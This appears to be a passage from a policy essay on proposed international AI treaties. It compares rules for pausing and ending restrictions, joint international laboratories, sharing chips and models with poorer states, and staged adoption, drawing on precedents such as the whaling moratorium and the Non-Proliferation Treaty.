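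A conditional treaty can still be restrictive in practice. OpenAI has already found that one of its models met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic says it has met its threshold for faster AI research. If governments had adopted similar thresholds as triggers in 2025, they might already have ordered a pause.

The wording of the pause also determines which companies must stop. Scholefield and colleagues would pause only the model that failed its tests, so a rival a month behind could continue until its own model was tested. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed "coordinated pausing", in which a dangerous result at one company leads others to pause related work. That would stop the rival, but it would also stop companies whose own models had passed every test.

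The institutes would also have to trust one another. Testers who need access to a model's inner workings may need security clearance, so American and Chinese officials would mostly test their own countries' models. Each government would then have to accept the other's word that its leading company's model was safe. Joint testing would be more convincing, but developers would have to reveal more of their secrets to a foreign government.

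### How the restrictions would end

The Statement on Superintelligence would end the ban once there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support, but it sets no threshold for either. It's unclear whether 70% of researchers would be a broad consensus, or whether researchers at AI companies would count. A treaty could name a scientific panel and require, for instance, agreement from four-fifths of its members. Public support would be harder to measure across countries, some of which don't hold free elections.

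Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions in the paper that accompanies their draft:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people want, with a record of solving problems over several years
- established agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a globally monitored project that develops advanced AI with due caution

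They add that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power before ending the halt. Each extra condition is understandable, but together the conditions could make the halt very long. A government that believed researchers had solved alignment might still have to wait for a solution to unemployment.

The whaling ban shows how a promised review can fail to end a restriction. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero and promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990. Its scientists then developed a method for setting cautious catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used to reopen commercial whaling. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and by then many members opposed whaling regardless of the scientific advice. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. People who oppose whaling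 may welcome the result, but a company that invested because a scientific review was promised would have waited more than 30 years.

A fixed expiry date would prevent this, because governments would have to act to keep the restrictions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. For AI, an expiry date would address the fear of a permanent ban and give investors a date to plan around.

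If the halt had a fixed end date, companies would design their largest training runs in its final year and governments would try to stockpile chips, whether or not anyone had made superintelligence safe. The power to cap chip production in Article VI of the MIRI draft would limit the stockpiling, but it wouldn't ensure that safety research was finished by the end date. Any date would also be a guess, because the best length for a halt varies enormously with the assumed risk.

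A 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining in Antarctica. From 2048, any state with a vote on Antarctic affairs can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban stays until binding rules are in place for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. Applied to AI, this would mean that governments could not lift the halt until they had agreed how to license later development.

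| Rule for ending | Who would decide | If governments can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues' suggested conditions | The United States and China | The halt continues |
| Fixed expiry date | Nobody has to | The restrictions end |
| Antarctic model | Members, once licensing rules exist | The ban continues |

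The most important part of any ending clause is probably how it handles disagreement between governments, which is likely. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could prolong the halt for everyone. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear treaty. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit. If it then worked toward superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These rules would make it much harder to cheat by withdrawing, but they would also leave a member little chance of regaining the freedom to innovate by leaving.

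A renewable term of perhaps five years seems better than an unlimited one if safety research moves quickly, but much more dangerous if it doesn't. Drafters could therefore set different terms for different restrictions. The ban on designing more efficient chips, which would raise costs for many ordinary users, could expire unless members renewed it every few years, while the ban on the largest training runs could stay in force until members agreed on a replacement.

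### A joint international laboratory

Some proposals would let advanced AI development continue in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that would fall as methods improved. Miotti, now of ControlAI, has therefore proposed both a ban and a lawful way to continue development.

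The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions that people could understand and control. It would make them more capable only if it could show they were safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools, such as ones extending AlphaFold's work on proteins, and general-purpose systems would come later. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, present the same laboratory as a way to allow innovation once world leaders and experts judge it safe.

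Having the laboratory would address the complaint that a halt gives up advanced AI altogether. Medicine might still get better general-purpose models, and researchers could study systems that nobody else could lawfully train. But the laboratory would give companies almost no additional room to innovate, because a start-up could use what it released but could not compete with it.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising research could "limit innovation" and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would preserve some competition between ideas, but it would create more sites to guard and more people who could leak a model.

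Scientists at the laboratory would face background checks, prison for disclosing secrets, and a ban on similar work after they left. The laboratory would also have to withhold some of its best results, because a method that made a small, controllable model more capable might do the same for the largest models. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

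The greater danger is that the laboratory succeeds and its managers, or the government with the most influence over them, control the world's most powerful AI and have no rival. Carlsmith's warning about institutions that approve further progress applies even more strongly to one that also develops the AI. Dividing control among governments would help, but a deadlocked board could leave the laboratory idle.

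Other proposals would limit even a joint laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would have a joint laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP, but forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used 20 times that upper limit. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint laboratory from the audits and pauses they propose. That seems wise, because good intentions and international funding would not make a dangerous model safer.

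Scher and colleagues include a monitored global project only as a possible condition for lifting restrictions. Starting with the restrictions would give governments time to build trust and test their inspectors before they put their best researchers and chips in a joint laboratory. People would wait longer for the benefits, but a joint laboratory makes more sense as a way to end a halt than as something to set up when the halt begins.

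### Sharing models and chips

A country with no leading AI company gives up little by promising not to train enormous models, but it also has little reason to let in inspectors. Drafters can offer it finished models, chips, or a say in decisions, though these differ a lot in value.

Finished models are the easiest to share. Hausenloy and colleagues note that one more country can use a scientific discovery at little or no extra cost, so the laboratory they propose could give its results to every member. This applies to a list of protein structures, but less to a chatbot, which needs chips and electricity for every answer. If general-purpose systems eventually earned large profits, they would have members share those too, but they don't explain how.

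The MIRI draft would let members buy chips, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to a fellow member, would require the approval of the United States and China, because a country could build factories and then leave the treaty. India could therefore buy chips freely but might never get permission to build an advanced chip industry of its own. Poorer members would at least be spared the cost of running the system, since Executive Council members would pay its regular budget.

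Non-members would have less access to AI chips and models but might not lose it entirely. The draft would let them rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention that governments could also cut off remote access to chips, or even to AI models. Cutting off models would put more pressure on a hostile government, but it would also harm people who had no say in its foreign policy, such as patients at a clinic that relies on an AI medical assistant.

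The concern that poorer states would lose out is partly about power. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, but acknowledge that wide participation in research conflicts with security. As a compromise, they propose broad membership in the halt but limit who can take part in the most advanced research. Under either proposal, a poor country could accept all the restrictions and still have no scientists involved in that research.

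A treaty could make the offer firmer by reserving part of any capped chip supply for poorer members. If yearly production were limited to five million H100-equivalents and 2% were reserved, those members could buy 100,000 chips. The chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so the promise would mean little without loans or subsidies. A rotating Executive Council seat for smaller states would cost the great powers less money, but the draft gives each council member a veto, which the great powers would be unlikely to share.

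Trade could be a stronger incentive than aid. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries that enforce common AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. For a country with a growing software industry, access to American and Chinese customers could matter more than free models. But a government that wants to comply might still fail certification because it can't afford enough trained officials. Shared regional safety institutes, which Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, could do the testing for countries that can't afford their own institutes.

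### Adopting a treaty in stages

Governments could adopt the least restrictive parts first. Appendix C of the MIRI draft sketches six stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as one hypothetical path:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and testing ways to check compliance.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, leaving out parameters and algorithms, and warn each other of major training runs.
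3. They negotiate limits and try out inspections.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

Companies would lose little freedom at first, and each stage would produce evidence for the next. Before banning anything, governments would learn how many chips they had missed and how often inspections disrupted legitimate work. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of first building the ability to slow AI development.

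But the plan has no dates and no rule for moving from one stage to the next. Governments could stay at the second stage indefinitely, exchanging reports while the models improved. Some legal scholars favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and add detailed protocols later, as they did with climate change. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that the convention should list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. Negotiations could still fall behind schedule, but missing a date would at least embarrass those responsible.

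The full agreement could also take effect gradually. Appendix D of the same paper has a longer schedule for monitoring chips than the 120 days in Article V. Authorities would start with clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, so the majority would come under monitoring almost at once. A university would still have time to move its machines, but a dishonest owner would also have up to two years to hide some.

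Lawyers took up the subject in the autumn of 2026 on Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal work. In November, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational strategy for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, holds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

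Reporting and audits would fit the early stages of the MIRI plan or the conditional treaty, and either country could start them without first agreeing to a halt. Whether restraint is rational for both countries depends partly on how much each trusts the other, and exchanging reports for a few years would be a fairly easy way to find out.
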